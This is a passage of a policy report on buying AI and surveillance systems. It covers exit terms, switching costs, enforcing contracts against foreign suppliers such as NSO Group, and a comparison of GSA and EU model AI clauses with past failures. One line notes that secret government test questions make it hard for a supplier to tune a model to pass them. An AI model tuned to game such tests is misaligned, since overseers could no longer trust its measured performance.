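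These terms are better than most in the public record, but the government still didn't leave at the first opportunity. On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would run until 2029, and called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". Ministers gave continuity of care as the reason. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the tender for a replacement will start in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months.

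Much of the reason is timing. To choose a successor by March 2027, the health service would have had to start an 18-month tender by September 2025. The campaign group Foxglove objects that the contract already obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends, so ministers could have ended it in 2027 without interrupting the service (EuropeanPowell (2026), in *One end date is not an exit*). If Foxglove is right, Palantir's service could have lasted until March 2029 whether or not ministers ended the contract. But ending it would have let the health service leave as soon as a replacement was ready, and would have put pressure on it to start the tender at once.

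The new timetable is also tight. A tender that starts in July 2027 would finish around January 2029, leaving under three months before the current contract ends to move the 168 hospital trusts that had signed up by June 2026. One that starts in October would finish after the contract ends. The government will probably need the transition support or one of the one-year options. Frith didn't say whether Palantir may bid for the new contract. If it does, it will be the only bidder that wouldn't have to move those trusts to a new system.

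The Swiss army avoided these problems by not buying. According to the Swiss magazine Republik, army staff who assessed Palantir's software in late 2024 concluded that they could not rule out US government access to the data, and that the army would depend on Palantir's specialists to run the software. They recommended considering alternatives. Palantir disputed Republik's account and went to court in Zurich to make the magazine publish its reply. By not buying, the army also gave up software that the British ministry considered important enough to buy without competition.

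German police forces buy software state by state. Bavaria signed a framework contract with Palantir in 2022 that other states could join without holding their own tender. Baden-Württemberg joined in March 2025, for about €25 million over five years, although its parliament didn't give the police the legal power to use such software until November. The interior ministry reportedly signed early because Palantir's price offer was about to expire, and the contract reportedly gave the state no right to leave before the five years were up. The governing parties later said they wanted a European replacement when the contract ends. In North Rhine-Westphalia, which had bought from Palantir earlier, the total cost reportedly reached about €39 million, compared with an early estimate of about €14 million.

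Palantir tells its German critics that the data stays on the police's own servers and that customers can export it in open formats. Bavaria had a Fraunhofer research institute examine the source code, and the institute reported finding no back doors. That finding addresses secret access but doesn't help a state that wants to leave. Exporting the data covers only the first row of the port city's table. A police force that leaves Palantir would still have to rebuild its searches and its links to other databases, and retrain its analysts.

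### What the law does for cloud customers

An EU buyer whose system runs on a supplier's servers has some rights without negotiating them. The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, lets a cloud customer leave with at most two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move. It can extend this to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer must have at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Since January 2024, providers have been allowed to charge only their own costs for a switch, and from 12 January 2027 they can't charge for it at all.

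If the port city is in the EU, these rules probably cover its language-model assistant but not its matcher, which runs on the city's own machines. They are also weaker for specialised AI than for plain storage. The city has a right to export its inputs, the outputs and the records of its use, but not the supplier's trade secrets or intellectual property, which may well include a model that the supplier has fine-tuned on the city's data. Services built mainly for one customer are exempt from several of the duties, and a fixed-term contract may still impose a penalty for leaving early.

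The ban on charges also removes very little of the cost. Cloud companies typically charge about 0.09 per gigabyte to move data out, so moving a 50,000-gigabyte archive costs around 4,500, or about 0.025% of the port city's 18 million.

An inquiry into the cloud market by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, published in July 2025, found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. Low switching could mean that customers were satisfied, but the inquiry also found obstacles, including fees for moving data out, services that don't work with a rival's, and Microsoft licensing terms that made it more expensive to run its software on competitors' clouds. The inquiry recommended that the authority consider investigating both companies under newer powers that allow binding rules. A British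 port city can't count on the Data Act's rights unless its contract includes them.

### Exit terms and what they cost

The port city can get most of the reduction from 18 million to 7 million by writing six terms into the tender, when several bidders are still competing for the contract.

The city should own the officers' verdicts that serve as labels, the record of threshold settings, and the connections to police databases that it has paid for. The supplier keeps its model. This should add little to the price, because the supplier has already promised not to train on the city's data. But a bidder that hoped to sell the same connections to other cities will ask for a higher price.

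The export has to be usable by another firm without the supplier's help. For a face matcher, it has to include the original photographs on the watch list as well as the lists of numbers computed from them. The supplier should document the format and produce a complete export once a year, which might cost 250,000 over the contract. Firms whose products can't produce such an export will have to add the function or not bid.

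The city should agree a price for handover help before it awards the contract. It might reserve 200 days of the supplier's engineers at 1,500 a day, or 300,000 in total, and pay only for the days it uses. It should also have the right to keep the old system running month by month, at the old price, for up to six months. The supplier will charge something for keeping staff available for this.

Escrow helps if the supplier withdraws, as Huawei did from Valenciennes, but does little in an ordinary change of supplier, when the city's licence ends anyway. The escrow agent's fees and a yearly test of the deposit might come to 250,000 over five years. Few developers of leading language models would agree to deposit their models, so requiring escrow for the assistant could leave the city with hardly any bidders. The city should require escrow only for the matcher.

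Shorter contracts give the city more chances to leave, but they give the supplier less time to recover its installation costs. If those costs were 6 million, spreading them over five years would add 1.2 million a year to the price, and spreading them over three would add 2 million. The city could instead sign for three years with two one-year options, pay the 1.2 million a year, and owe the remaining 2.4 million if it leaves after three years. A bidder that knows it will recover its installation costs has less reason to raise its price.

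Finally, the city should test a change of supplier before it needs one. In the third year it could pay a rival perhaps 500,000 to load a month's export and run the rival's matcher on a few cameras for a week. The test would show which files are missing while the present supplier still has two years of fees to lose. It would also give the city a real figure for its switching costs and show the supplier that the city can leave. The city should start the tender for the next contract soon afterwards. If the tender takes 18 months and the two systems overlap for three, it has to start at least 21 months before the current contract ends.

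Strict terms may also drive some bidders away. If bidders' costs are spread evenly between 45 and 60 million and competition pushes the price down to the second-lowest cost, the expected price is 50 million with five bidders, 51 million with four, and 52.5 million with three. If the six terms drive away two of the five bidders and the city uses all the handover days, it pays about 3.8 million more in total, leaving aside anything extra that bidders charge for ownership and for keeping staff available. The terms lower the renewal ceiling by 11 million, so they are worth including if the supplier would otherwise have taken more than about a third of that.

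## Enforcing the terms against a foreign supplier

Good exit terms make the rest of the port city's contract easier to enforce, because a supplier takes complaints more seriously from a customer that can leave. The city also has milder remedies than leaving. The table lists all its remedies from weakest to strongest.

| Remedy | In the port city | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Written notice with a date for the repair | Costs the supplier nothing by itself |
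| Withheld payment | The city keeps back part of the 2.5 million quarterly fee | Works only on fees the city hasn't yet paid |
| Agreed damages | The supplier owes 1,000 for each day the false positive rate exceeds its limit | Suppliers usually insist on a cap |
| Suspension | The city switches the matcher off until it passes a new test | The police lose about 150 correct alerts a day |
| Step-in | The city or another firm runs the system at the supplier's expense | Needs skilled staff and a working copy of the model |
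| Termination | The city ends the contract | The city needs a replacement |
| Exclusion | The city rejects the supplier's later bids | Doesn't deter a supplier that is leaving the market |

The charge of 1,000 a day applies if an update triples the false positive rate to 0.03%. The 200 extra false alerts take up police time worth about 530 a day, and the rest covers the harm to the people officers stop. Because the sum is agreed in advance, the city doesn't have to prove its loss. English courts enforce such sums unless they are out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest, so a charge of a million a day would probably fail.

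The milder remedies also create the record a buyer needs to exclude a supplier from later tenders. Under the EU's 2014 directive, a buyer can exclude a firm for poor past work for up to three years, but only if the failures led to termination, damages or a comparable sanction. A city that has only complained by telephone can't exclude the supplier for those failures.

A supplier may not believe a threat to terminate when the police depend on its system. Suppose a breach costs the port city 3 million a year, and the contract, which the city had expected to renew, has two years left. An 18-month tender and a three-month overlap would take up 21 of the 24 months, so terminating would save the city only three months of the breach, or 750,000, while switching suppliers would cost 7 million even with good exit terms.

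The city can make the threat believable by naming the runner-up in the tender as a replacement, which the EU directive seems to allow if the clause is clear enough. If the runner-up could take over in six months, the city would avoid 18 months of the breach, worth 4.5 million. The contract can also make the supplier pay the moving costs if its own breach ends the contract, backed by a bank guarantee of, say, 5 million. Leaving would then cost the city 2 million and save it 4.5 million. If the bank charged 1% a year, the guarantee would add about 250,000 to the price over five years. Bidders may fear that the city would claim the money unfairly, so the guarantee could require an independent expert to confirm the breach before the bank pays.

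### Courts, arbitration and assets abroad

The guarantee should come from a bank in the city's own country, because a foreign supplier may own nothing there. To collect more than the guarantee, the city needs a ruling that courts abroad will enforce. Whether they will depends on which country's law governs the contract and on who decides disputes.

The port city will usually want its own law to govern the contract, because its lawyers know it. Its courts sit in public and can act quickly, but other countries may not enforce their judgments. A 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments covers the UK and nearly all of the EU, but neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Decisions by arbitrators, private judges the two sides choose, are easier to enforce abroad. More than 170 countries, including the United States, China and Israel, have joined the 1958 New York Convention. Courts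 in those countries must enforce a foreign arbitral award unless a narrow exception applies, for example because the losing side had no proper notice of the case.

Even so, enforcement can take many years. In 2011 Antrix, an Indian state-owned company, cancelled a contract to lease satellite capacity to the firm Devas. Arbitrators ruled for Devas in 2015, but a US appeals court did not enforce the award until August 2026, when it was worth over $2 billion. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Enforces $2B Devas Satellite Award*, the court held for the first time that a defendant can't resist an international award by arguing that another court would be a better place for the dispute.

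The port city could send claims for money to arbitration in a neutral country. Arbitration is usually private, so residents might never learn that the city had complained about false alerts unless the contract required both sides to publish the award. The city could still use its own courts for urgent orders, such as one that forbids the supplier to delete logs.

A supplier owned by a foreign state may claim state immunity, which protects states from other countries' courts. Most countries now make an exception for commercial deals, and a state company that agrees to arbitrate usually gives up its immunity from the case itself. Its assets may still be immune from seizure, so the contract should explicitly waive both kinds of immunity.

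Arbitrators normally have no power over firms that didn't agree to arbitrate. If the port city buys through a reseller, a ruling against the reseller doesn't bind the developer. The undertaking that the city requires from the developer should therefore contain the same arbitration clause. If the reseller is a small local subsidiary, the city should also ask the parent company to guarantee the subsidiary's debts. Under English law, a contract between the reseller and the developer can also give the city the right to enforce particular terms, even though the city didn't sign it.

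### WhatsApp v NSO Group

WhatsApp won the largest judgment against a spyware seller, NSO Group, although it was neither NSO's customer nor its supplier. In May 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 phones. WhatsApp had not signed NSO's customer contracts, so it couldn't enforce the limits that NSO said they contained. But NSO had sent the attacks through WhatsApp's servers, including 43 times through servers in California that month, and had broken the terms of service that every WhatsApp user accepts. WhatsApp sued on those grounds in October 2019.

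NSO first claimed to share the immunity of the governments it worked for. American courts rejected the claim, and the Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal in January 2023. Israel's controls on exporting Pegasus's code also obstructed the case. When Judge Phyllis Hamilton ordered NSO to produce the code, the company offered to let only an Israeli citizen inspect it, in Israel. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Israeli officials had taken documents from NSO's offices in 2020 to keep them out of the case. Hamilton penalised NSO for failing to produce the code, and in December 2024 she ruled that it had broken American hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms.

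In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages, according to Rijo's *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (2026). That October Hamilton cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, about $4 million. The final total of roughly $4.4 million is about $3,200 per phone, and about a seventh of what Estonia agreed to pay for Pegasus. The money goes to WhatsApp and its parent company, Meta, not to the people whose phones NSO's customers attacked.

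Hamilton's permanent injunction matters more than the damages. It forbids NSO to develop or sell any technology that interacts with WhatsApp without permission, and orders it to delete the code it has and cut off customers' access to it. The order doesn't bind NSO's government customers, but it affects them because they rely on NSO for new ways into phones. The Record's *Judge rules that NSO cannot continue to install spyware via WhatsApp* reports that NSO predicted "catastrophic" damage to its business, but Hamilton refused to suspend the order during the company's appeal. The appeal was still pending on 20 May 2026, when the press-freedom group CPJ (2026) and ten other organisations filed a brief supporting the injunction. The appeals court doesn't seem to have ruled since.

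In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the injunction. A Meta investigator said he had linked 23 new WhatsApp accounts to NSO, but WhatsApp didn't explain how because the details would help attackers avoid detection. Hamilton refused the request on 16 October because WhatsApp hadn't offered "clear and convincing evidence" of a breach. She did not find that NSO had obeyed the order. She wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail it gave, according to Smalley's *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (2026).

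Natalia Krapiva of the digital-rights group Access Now told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Her concern is reasonable, since Apple had dropped its suit against NSO in 2024 for fear of exposing security information. But a court can hardly punish a company on evidence that neither the judge nor the company can check. The port city can avoid this dilemma by agreeing with its supplier, in their contract, that an expert bound to secrecy will examine sensitive evidence, such as how the city planted invented people in its data, and that the expert's findings will be binding.

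### The Spanish inquiry

A criminal inquiry in Spain made much less progress with NSO. In 2022 the Spanish government disclosed that Pegasus had infected the phones of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez and members of his cabinet. Judge José Luis Calama of the National Court asked Israel for information about NSO and for permission to question its chief executive. He shelved the case in July 2023 after Israel ignored four requests, according to The Times of Israel's *Spain closes probe into Pegasus spyware over Israel's 'complete lack of cooperation'*.

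Calama reopened the inquiry in 2024 to use evidence from a French investigation into Pegasus. The French evidence didn't identify the attacker, Israel still didn't help, and he shelved the case again in January 2026. He said it would stay dormant unless Israel answered, which he thought unlikely, or new evidence appeared (The Diplomat in Spain's *The National Court dismisses the ‘Pegasus case’ for the second time* (2026)). Ara's *The courts will not investigate the spying on Pedro Sánchez with Pegasus* reports that the court called Israel's conduct a "clear breach" of its international obligations, but a Spanish judge cannot enforce them.

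*Pegasus vuelve al debate* (García, 2026) reports that the inquiry was still stalled in September, when opposition parties suggested that Morocco had obtained material that gave it influence over Sánchez. The government has never formally blamed Morocco, and no court has identified the attacker. A separate case about Catalan politicians is still open. A Barcelona court reopened it in June 2026, six years after the politicians complained (Solé Altimira, 2026, *El juez tarda dos años en tramitar el recurso contra el cierre*).

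Israel limited access to evidence in both the American and the Spanish cases. Hamilton could still act, because NSO was a party to the lawsuit and she could penalise it for failing to produce evidence. Calama needed information from a company he could not compel, and could get it only through a government that had licensed the company's exports. The port city should therefore require its supplier to keep a full copy of its support records and any records of the city's searches in the city's own country, where a local judge can order their release.

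### When the buyer is the abuser

All these remedies depend on the buyer wanting to enforce the contract. If the port city's police secretly add the strike's organisers to the watch list, the city itself is in breach. The supplier earns 10 million a year and may prefer to ignore the breach, and the two sides can usually agree to waive a term. Anyone else who wants the police to stop has to rely on powers outside the contract.

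| Who | What they can do | What often stops them |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | Sue the buyer or the supplier | They don't know about the surveillance, or no court will hear them |
| Parliament | Question officials, cut the budget, change the law | The governing party has the majority |
| Audit office | Trace the money and publish its findings | It can rarely order anyone to stop |
| Data regulator | Inspect the system and order changes | Exemptions for national security |
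| Exporting state | Withdraw the licence or have the supplier cut off service | It wants good relations with the buyer |

People harmed abroad have had mixed results in court. Journalists from El Faro, a news organisation in Central America, sued NSO in California in 2022 over at least 226 Pegasus infections of its employees' phones. A judge dismissed the case, an appeals court revived it, and the lower court dismissed it again on 30 September 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The institute represents the journalists and plans to appeal. WhatsApp could sue more easily in an American court because its own servers and terms of service were at issue.

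One British case is against a buyer, the state of Bahrain. Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed, Bahraini activists living in the UK, allege that Bahrain's agents infected their computers with spyware from around September 2011, and that they suffered psychiatric harm when they found out in 2014. Bahrain claimed immunity because its agents were probably abroad. In July 2026 the UK Supreme Court rejected the immunity claim by three votes to two in *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026). The majority held that hacking a computer in Britain is an act in Britain, wherever the hacker is. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought that a hacker acts where he types the commands, and that the ruling put Britain in breach of international law.

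The court assumed the allegations were true when it decided on immunity, so the activists still have to prove them, 15 years after the alleged hacking. The ruling makes it easier for exiles to sue a foreign government that spies on them in Britain. It doesn't help people whose own government watches them at home. They depend on their own courts, as Edward Bridges did in Wales.

In 2018 Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that a fund for victims of crime had given 25 million zloty to the national anti-corruption bureau, and journalists later connected the payment to the spyware Pegasus. The auditors had found the payment without access to the spyware or its targets. The governing party controlled the lower house of parliament, so the opposition-led Senate held its own inquiry in 2022, but it could not compel witnesses. The full extent of the surveillance became public only after an election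 changed the government, when the prosecutor general reported in 2024 that the Polish authorities had used Pegasus against 578 people.

The port city can write the contract to help these outsiders enforce its limits on use. The contract can require the supplier to report suspected misuse to the audit office and the data regulator, and protect the supplier's fees if it does. It can also make any waiver of the limits invalid unless the council approves it in a public vote, and give residents the right to enforce the limits in court. The EU's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad already let the people whose data is sent enforce many of the terms, although they don't sign the contract. Residents can use such a right only if the contract is public, so the city should refuse any confidentiality clause, including one in a loan, that would hide the limits.

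## Testing published model clauses against the documented failures

The port city's lawyers don't have to draft all of these terms themselves, because several public bodies publish model clauses, contract terms that buyers can copy into their tenders. The main sets are newer than most of the failures they might have prevented, so the best available test is to compare their wording with what went wrong.

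### Four sets of clauses

The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for procurement teams, lists sets of clauses from the EU, the Australian government and the GovAI Coalition, among others. These three sets are not binding until a buyer puts them into a contract.

A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission wrote the EU model contractual clauses, starting from terms the City of Amsterdam drew up in 2018. The 2025 update follows the AI Act and has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks, check its data sets for bias, keep logs, document the system, allow for human oversight, meet stated accuracy levels and accept audits. The Act won't impose its high-risk duties until December 2027, so a city that signs the full version now gets many of them by contract a year early.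 But the clauses leave acceptance tests, payment, liability and governing law to the rest of the contract, and payment and acceptance give a buyer most of its influence over the supplier.

Australia's model clauses come from the Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on technology. They cover sellers that build AI for an agency and sellers that use AI while providing some other service, such as a consultant who pastes an agency's documents into a chatbot. Buyers easily overlook the second case because they don't think of themselves as buying AI.

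The GovAI Coalition's template vendor agreement goes with its AI FactSheet, and members can edit both. The 39 completed FactSheets that Kuehnert and colleagues studied show that suppliers often fill them in badly, but they don't show how many cities have signed the agreement. Nobody seems to have counted the contracts that use any of these three sets of clauses, or compared them with contracts that don't.

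The fourth set, GSA's clause for American federal agencies, is the only one officials must use. It also has the best public record of what suppliers would and wouldn't accept, because GSA published two drafts for comment in 2026 and rewrote the clause after each.

### How the GSA clause changed

GSA published a draft AI clause on 6 March 2026 and planned to add it to the Schedules, its standing contracts for commercial products, in a routine update. Suppliers had very little time to comment, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). GSA then delayed the update and extended the comment deadline to 3 April, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*.

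Two terms in that draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), were very broad. One prohibited foreign AI, including any component that a non-US entity had "manufactured, developed, or controlled". Read literally, it would have excluded an American product with one French open-source component. The other gave the government a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

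The Pentagon had formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk three days earlier, after the company refused a very similar term. The GSA draft would have extended that term to civilian agencies. It did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, so a model could have kept refusing requests that its developer had trained it to refuse.

The table shows how five other matters changed between the drafts and the final clause.

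| Matter | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI capability | Language models that process government data | Language models the government is buying, if they are a material feature |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the "unbiased AI principles" | A duty to follow the principles | "Reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective |
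| Companies bound besides the contractor | Anyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI | Companies in four defined roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension by the government | Until performance issues are fixed | Until performance issues are fixed | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning | Reasonable costs, no cap | A cap, with the percentage left blank | At most 25% of the affected order |

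The June draft also replaced the ban on foreign AI with a requirement that contractors use, as far as they could, models that American companies develop and run and from which no foreign government can compel disclosure of data. It allowed incidental foreign components if they brought no security risk or foreign control (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). GSA narrowed its licence from any lawful purpose to the work described in the contract or order, but kept the ban on refusals based on the supplier's policies. An agency would therefore have been able to insist on a use only if its order already covered it.

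Suppliers gained other protections in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that suppliers would not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. They would be liable for decommissioning costs only if they failed to fix a problem after specific written notice, and the government would have to explain why it was terminating the contract.

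### What the objections achieved

Contractors' most practical complaint was that the clause made them answer for companies they couldn't control. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-employee firm that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the firm would have had to vouch for its AI provider's compliance with every provision. If the provider is a leading developer, a firm that size has little bargaining power.

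The June draft was meant to solve this by defining four roles, from the model's developer to the company that delivers the finished product, each with its own list of duties. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These developers may not know that a contractor is using their model, and they have no contract in which to accept duties. Nvidia, which makes chips and also publishes open models, wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

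GSA largely accepted this argument, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The final clause binds subcontractors only if they handle government data. A contractor need not pass on the rules about foreign control for open-source components or for fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. Models with only their weights published aren't exempt. The contractor remains responsible for the clause as a whole, but need only use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors.

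The rule works well for confidentiality, since a company that never sees the data can't leak it, but less well for the model's behaviour. If a contractor downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the developer had already determined most of the model's behaviour before the sale and has promised the government nothing. The agency then depends on its own tests and whatever the contractor can find out about the model.

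Suppliers and digital-rights groups, which rarely agree, had both opposed the "unbiased AI principles". Suppliers said they couldn't guarantee neutrality, and digital-rights groups feared that officials would use the requirement to push developers towards their own politics. GSA removed most of the wording. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had warned about OneGov's introductory prices, responded "Hallelujah" and thought the change showed that the requirement was technically and contractually unworkable (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

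GSA couldn't drop the idea altogether, because the president's executive order still applies. Agencies can ask a supplier for documents about how it tests for the principles, and they can test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, objected that this phrase could mean very different things to different people. She is right, and the paired prompts that the port city could use for its own assistant would be a better basis for a test.

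Tillipman also influenced what counts as government data. Suppliers collect records of how customers use their systems, and she argued that together these records can reveal what an agency is doing even if no single record does. The clause now protects information that exists because the government used the model and that reveals how it works or supports a material inference about its non-public activities. If the police in the port city used the assistant five times as much on the night before a raid, a supplier could notice the increase from the number of requests alone.

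Some suppliers were still unhappy. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the whole rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a group of technology companies, said in October that several parts could still discourage companies from selling to the government. GSA plans a formal rulemaking with another round of comments, so the wording may change again.

### The final terms in use

Contracting officers have had to include the clause in new contracts since 19 October, and they may add it to existing ones. The clause is too recent for there to be evidence of how agencies enforce it.

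The clause overrides conflicting supplier policies, including terms that a user accepts by clicking a button or visiting a website, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A small buyer could easily copy this rule, which would stop the port city's supplier from adding a restriction in the third year by updating its website. But the rule helps only if the buyer's own text covers the point in dispute. If the contract doesn't say whether the police may search for strike organisers, the supplier's usage policy on that point doesn't conflict with the contract, so the clause doesn't override it.

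Contractors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. They have seven days to report a material change that makes a model's answers more biased or less accurate, or that weakens its safeguards. The seven days start when the supplier identifies the change, as Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, so the notice may come after the change has taken effect. If the port city copied this term for its matcher and an update tripled the false positive rate, the police would receive 1,400 extra false alerts during the seven days, on top of those that arrived before the supplier noticed. A supplier that never measured its error rate in the city would never have to report the increase.

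The June draft also required 30 days' notice before a planned change, including any change made to comply with a foreign government's rules. A buyer of imported AI would benefit from copying that provision.

When a supplier replaces a model, it must use "reasonable efforts" to let the agency run the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. If another company controls the retirement, the contractor need only tell the agency within five business days and use its best efforts to arrange access to the successor. Zava, who writes about technology management, describes a recent case in which Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that one of its Claude models would retire on 30 November. A contractor that passed this on by the deadline, 7 October, would have left an agency 54 days, enough for a 30-day comparison if the replacement was already available.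 OpenAI planned to shut down its own tool for evaluating models on 30 November too, so a buyer that relied on it would have had to rebuild its tests at the same time. The port city should keep its test questions and grading method on its own machines.

The government may run automated tests on the system as its users see it. This matters because a separate demonstration version may have different standing instructions. The March draft let the government keep its test questions secret, which makes it hard for a supplier to tune a model to pass. A fair clause for the port city would require the government to disclose the results and, if the supplier disputes them, to give the questions to an independent expert.

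When a contract ends, the supplier must delete the government's data, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", and document the deletion. Embeddings are lists of numbers computed from text or images, so the wording would also cover those a matcher computes from faces. The quoted phrase is the most useful one in the clause for the port city to copy.

The liability cap can fall well short of a buyer's losses. If the port city ordered 10 million a year, the 25% cap would be 2.5 million, but changing supplier would cost 7 million even with good exit terms. A cap based on price gives the least protection to a buyer paying an introductory price. An agency that pays $1 could recover at most 25 cents. A buyer can avoid this by setting the cap at a share of the price or a fixed sum, whichever is higher.

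### Comparing the clauses with the failures

The final GSA clause covers only language models, so it would not have applied to most of the failures described so far, which involved cameras, face matching and spyware. The March draft applied to all AI and would have had the right scope. The EU's high-risk clauses were written for systems such as the port city's matcher. The table therefore shows what each clause's wording would do if a buyer copied it into a contract for any system. The last column lists what the port city would have to add.

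| Failure | GSA clause | EU high-risk clauses | What the city must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability supplied free that the city didn't need | Does not address: the final clause drops out if nobody requires or uses the AI function | Does not address: the stated purpose helps only if there is a contract | Treat gifts as purchases at market value, and keep new functions off until an official approves them |
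| Copies of data abroad | Prevents on paper: no removal from agreed premises without written consent (March and June drafts) | Does not address location: limits the purposes for which the supplier may use the data | Planted records and an inspection of the supplier's laboratory |
| Undisclosed remote access | Detects: staff access logged and visible to the buyer (March draft) | Does not address specifically: general cybersecurity duty | Connections that only the city can open |
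| Untested bias | Detects: the buyer's own automated tests | Detects: bias checks on data sets, and audits | Error rates for each group at every permitted threshold |
| Silent updates | Detects late: seven days after the supplier identifies the change | Detects some: new documentation after a substantial modification | Tests and approval before installation |
| Disputed uses | Prevents some disputes in the buyer's favour: overrides conflicting supplier policies | Does not address: states a purpose but gives no procedure for disputes | A list of permitted uses and a public body that can extend it |
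| No exit | Prevents in part: export in open formats (March and June drafts) | Prevents in part: the supplier hands over data sets | Priced handover help and a trial of a rival's system |

Neither set addresses the first failure, in which Valenciennes received face-recognition cameras as a gift and kept the face recognition off. The GSA clause does not apply if the government neither requires nor uses the language model in a product. That is reasonable for a word processor with an unwanted assistant, but it means the clause has no effect until somebody starts using the model. Buyers should add a rule that covers the change from unused to used.

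The data terms would have helped in Lahore, at least on paper. The March draft forbade moving data from the agreed premises without the agency's express written consent. BES said Huawei claimed that Pakistan had agreed but refused to show proof. Under the draft, BES could have pointed to the missing written consent. The final clause's duties would also have applied to BES, because it handled the police data. But the duty to report a violation within 72 hours falls on the contractor, so Huawei would have had to report itself. The city needs a way for subcontractors to report directly, which none of the GSA's terms provides.

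The March draft required suppliers to log and justify each time a person viewed government data, and to let the government see the log. This would have helped the customer in the Intellexa video, where an Intellexa employee entered the customer's system remotely through TeamViewer. But the log works only if it covers the supplier's connection, so the buyer must also control that connection. The final clause is less demanding, since it requires a record of human reviewers' access only to the extent that the system already keeps one.

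Both sets of clauses do best on untested bias. South Wales Police lost its case partly because it had never checked its software for bias. Either set would have given the force a right to do so, though the force would still have had to use it. The EU clauses also require the supplier to look for bias, and a supplier can examine training data that the buyer never sees. The GSA's June draft exempts trade secrets, and NEC could have cited that exemption for the details it withheld.

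Disputes over use are the hardest for a standard clause to settle, because the answer depends on the buyer's work. The GSA clause settles more of them than the EU clauses do, but in the government's favour. It would not protect the strike organisers in the port city if the police misused the system. Clauses written by buyers are unlikely to limit buyers much, so the elected council has to write those limits itself.

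### What a small state can obtain

GSA buys for the whole federal government, so if it had to give way on a term, a small state buying alone probably can't get that term either. GSA gave up its ban on foreign components and accepted a liability cap. In June it conceded that suppliers need not disclose code or weights. In several places the final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" or "best efforts". These concessions are rough evidence of what a small state can get, because GSA may have made some of them for political reasons, and it kept other terms that suppliers disliked.

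The terms that survived mostly require the supplier to provide information or do a little work. Giving notice of a change or a record of deletion takes nearly the same work for one customer as for a thousand. A small state should be able to obtain these, along with a promise not to train on its data and a right to test the system through the ordinary interface. It can also rely on measures that need no concession from the supplier, such as blocking outgoing connections, keeping its own test set, and switching the system off.

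The GSA's June draft preferred models whose operators no foreign government can compel to disclose data. This preference would backfire if a small state copied it literally. If the port city's country replaced "the United States" with its own name, every American developer would fail because of the CLOUD Act, and every Chinese developer because of the National Intelligence Law. The state would have to buy a domestic model, which may not exist, or run a downloaded model on its own machines. It would do better to require local hosting for sensitive data and accept foreign suppliers for the rest.

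The Open Contracting Partnership warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail. It recommends that buyers of off-the-shelf systems start with the supplier's standard licence and list the places where it falls short of their requirements. This suits a small state, which can then focus its limited influence on three or four gaps. The same guide says a good contract is short and clear, and a city that copied every term in the table, with all the additions, would have a long and unclear one.

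The cost of strict terms also depends on how many bidders a buyer attracts. In the calculation for the port city's exit terms, losing one of five bidders raised the expected price by 1 million. By the same arithmetic, losing one of three would raise it by 2.5 million, from 52.5 to 55 million. A small state usually starts with fewer bidders, so each term that drives one away raises the price it pays by more. If only one bidder remains, competition no longer limits the price.

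Buyers can find out which terms would drive bidders away by publishing a draft first, as GSA did. Suppliers will exaggerate their objections, so the city should ask each one which terms it can't meet, why, and what it would accept instead. It can then make a few terms compulsory and give bidders extra marks for meeting the others. If an independent audit of the model earned extra marks, for example, a bidder that couldn't offer one could still compete.

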